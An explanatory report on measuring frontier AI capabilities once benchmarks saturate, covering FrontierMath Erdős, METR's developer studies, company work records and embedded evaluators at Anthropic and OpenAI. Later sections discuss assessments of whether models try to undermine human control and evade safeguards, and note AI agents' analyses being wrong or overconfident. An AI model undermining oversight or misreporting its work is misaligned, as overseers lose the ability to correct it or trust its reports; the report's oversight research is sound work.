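The cost rises with the length of the tasks. If time horizons double every four months, the tasks have to be eight times as long after a year, and 50 of them would cost about $8 million. The leading developers could easily pay that, though a nonprofit might struggle. The time needed is harder to reduce, because a 256-hour task takes one person more than six working weeks, however many people METR hires. Models' time horizons would grow by about 30% in those weeks.

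The same researcher expected that, if progress continued at its current rate, by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models. This was already close to true in cybersecurity by November 2026. GPT-6 Cyber failed against every fully hardened target in FrontierCyber, but OpenAI still classed it as Critical.

A harder test is still the most direct way to rule out a capability, as long as its tasks are easier than the feared harm. Eventually there may be no such test left to build. If a model can cause the harm, an accurate test will show this, and the developer will need safeguards instead of a better measurement.

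### Problems that nobody has solved

A test made of unsolved problems doesn't saturate in the same way, because there is no human score to reach. FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 open conjectures, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from 652 problems that remained open on his website about the work of Paul Erdős, looking for ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

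Each model gets one attempt per problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a separate program then checks every step. Outsiders can therefore check a result without trusting a human marker or the model's developer, although they still have to trust that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

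Epoch AI ran five models. A pre-release version of Astra disproved one conjecture in 15 hours for $218 and proved another in 16 hours for $247. The other four (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1) solved nothing.

The budget rule affected even this small result. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated Astra's costs using Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half Astra's. Astra also disproved a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931, but the true cost was $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it. The correction is imperfect because the software showed Astra the lower costs while it worked, and Astra might have planned differently if it had seen the correct costs.

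Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports less systematic attempts with bigger budgets and different setups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with two problems for about $20,000 in the official benchmark run. The total of five is more relevant for anyone worried about a wealthy attacker.

Each problem can test models fairly only until somebody solves it, because once a proof is public, later models may learn it in training and repeat it. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

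Epoch can leave out the solved problems when it compares later models, but it then loses information about the earlier ones. Suppose a model released in 2027 solves five of the remaining 51. Astra's official score on those 51 is zero, the same as Sol's, because both problems Astra solved are among the 17. The comparison would show that the new model is better than Astra, but it would no longer show that Astra was better than Sol. The remaining problems are probably harder, too, so a score of 3% on them would indicate more capability than Astra's 3% did.

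Unsolved problems are also nearly useless for ruling out danger. In the first section's invented example, a developer began with a 10% chance that its model was dangerous and used a test that was easier than causing the harm. Suppose instead that the test is much harder than causing the harm, so a dangerous model passes only 3% of the time and a harmless one 0.1% of the time. A pass then raises the chance of danger from 10% to about 77%, but a fail lowers it only to 9.7%.

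Requiring a formal proof makes failure even less informative. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, its written proof was 18 pages long, and a later version in Lean was 1.2 million lines. A model could find the right argument and still score zero because the budget ran out before it finished formalising the proof.

First Proof, another mathematics project, uses problems that its contributors have solved but never published. Because people have already solved them, a model's failure is better evidence of how it compares with a working mathematician than failure on an unsolved problem would be. But the supply of such problems is small. In the second round, for seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four AI systems tested received a passing grade, and thirty experts had to review 39 submissions by hand.

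Cyber security also has unsolved problems, the unknown flaws in real software, and these gave OpenAI its best evidence about Astra. They have the same drawback, because a flaw stops being useful as a test once its details are public.

### Experiments with people

When the question is how much a model helps people, it makes sense to measure how they perform with and without it. In a METR study from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which nearly rules out a speed-up for those developers and tools.

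METR began a second study that August, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI now cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the new recruits, it cut task time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR doesn't trust these estimates, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone, and another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

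The effect can be large. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and every task would take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 35%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks with the 60% saving, the study measures an average saving of about 27%. If the developer holds back all of them, it measures 10%.

This error is a problem when trying to rule out a capability, because it makes AI look less helpful than it is and probably gets worse as AI improves. The study is still some evidence of change. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases that view partly on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

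METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but they would be less like the developers' normal work. METR could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, though people who hate working without it would then be even less likely to join.

The laboratory trial with novices avoided this problem by giving everyone the same tasks, but it took eight months. If time horizons double every four months, they quadruple over a trial of that length. So a trial can rule out a large effect from the models it used and still leave a developer unsure about the model they are about to release.

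### Records of real work

A company's own records are available much faster, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to stop using AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

If the figures are right, that is good evidence of a change in how Anthropic works, but the measure is near its ceiling and can rise by less than 20 more points, however much the models improve. It also counts a routine fix the same as a new idea. Anthropic describes how its employees progress from carrying out a specified task to designing an approach to a goal, and eventually to deciding which problems are worth working on. A model could write all the code and still do only the first of these jobs.

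Anthropic reports an index of how much of its research Claude leads, and OpenAI reports results on its own research tasks. These measures are closer to what matters, but the companies decide what counts as leading a project or completing a research task, so a change in definition could be mistaken for a change in the models.

The amount of code is easier to count. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumed that the code was as good as before and that the same job took the same number of lines. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his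 assumptions and conclusion.

Asking employees directly doesn't solve the problem of measuring capability beyond the top of a test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated informal staff polls at Anthropic as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort.

A developer can treat a rising share of work done by AI as a sign that something has changed, but only records that include failures can show what a model is unable to do. Anthropic's examples of ordinary research tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do were better evidence for ruling out a capability than any count of lines of code. Companies rarely publish such examples, so outsiders usually need internal access to see them.

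### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can examine failures, unreleased models and internal records without making them public. This can also take less work than building a test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of the pace of progress at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. That is about 1,100 hours, a third of the human work needed for a test with 50 tasks of 32 hours each.

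Anthropic's redactions made METR's published study harder for outsiders to check. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, acknowledged this in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat.

Anthropic's newer terms for METR leave less room for redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's. The six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic can redact only certain information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

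METR may also describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Only METR has this level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators on the lowest of three tiers, including SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Money can also weaken independence. METR accepts access and computing credits but takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy it also hired as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies were already business partners. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter.

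OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and describes assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These mainly examine whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them if they didn't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), for example, describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

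This work matters more once a developer can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, because the developer then depends on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. It also has an advantage over tests of a finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose earlier in development. But even a good report on safeguards won't show how capable the model is.

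OpenAI's rules for its assessors are stricter than Anthropic's rules for METR. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI said it expects to deepen the relationships.

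The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it breaks Altman's promise. The terms quoted in the post let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

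That right is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one, though they still can't check the result themselves. If Apollo reported that it found no serious failures but that OpenAI had removed a third of the evidence, readers would still have to decide how much to trust Apollo's judgement of the missing third.

Evaluators can help rule out a dangerous capability if they see a model repeatedly fail at necessary parts of the task under conditions that bring out its best performance. Access to a company doesn't provide this evidence if the company doesn't have it. METR had extensive access but could not rule out that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

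Outside researchers also need enough time to read what they receive. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.
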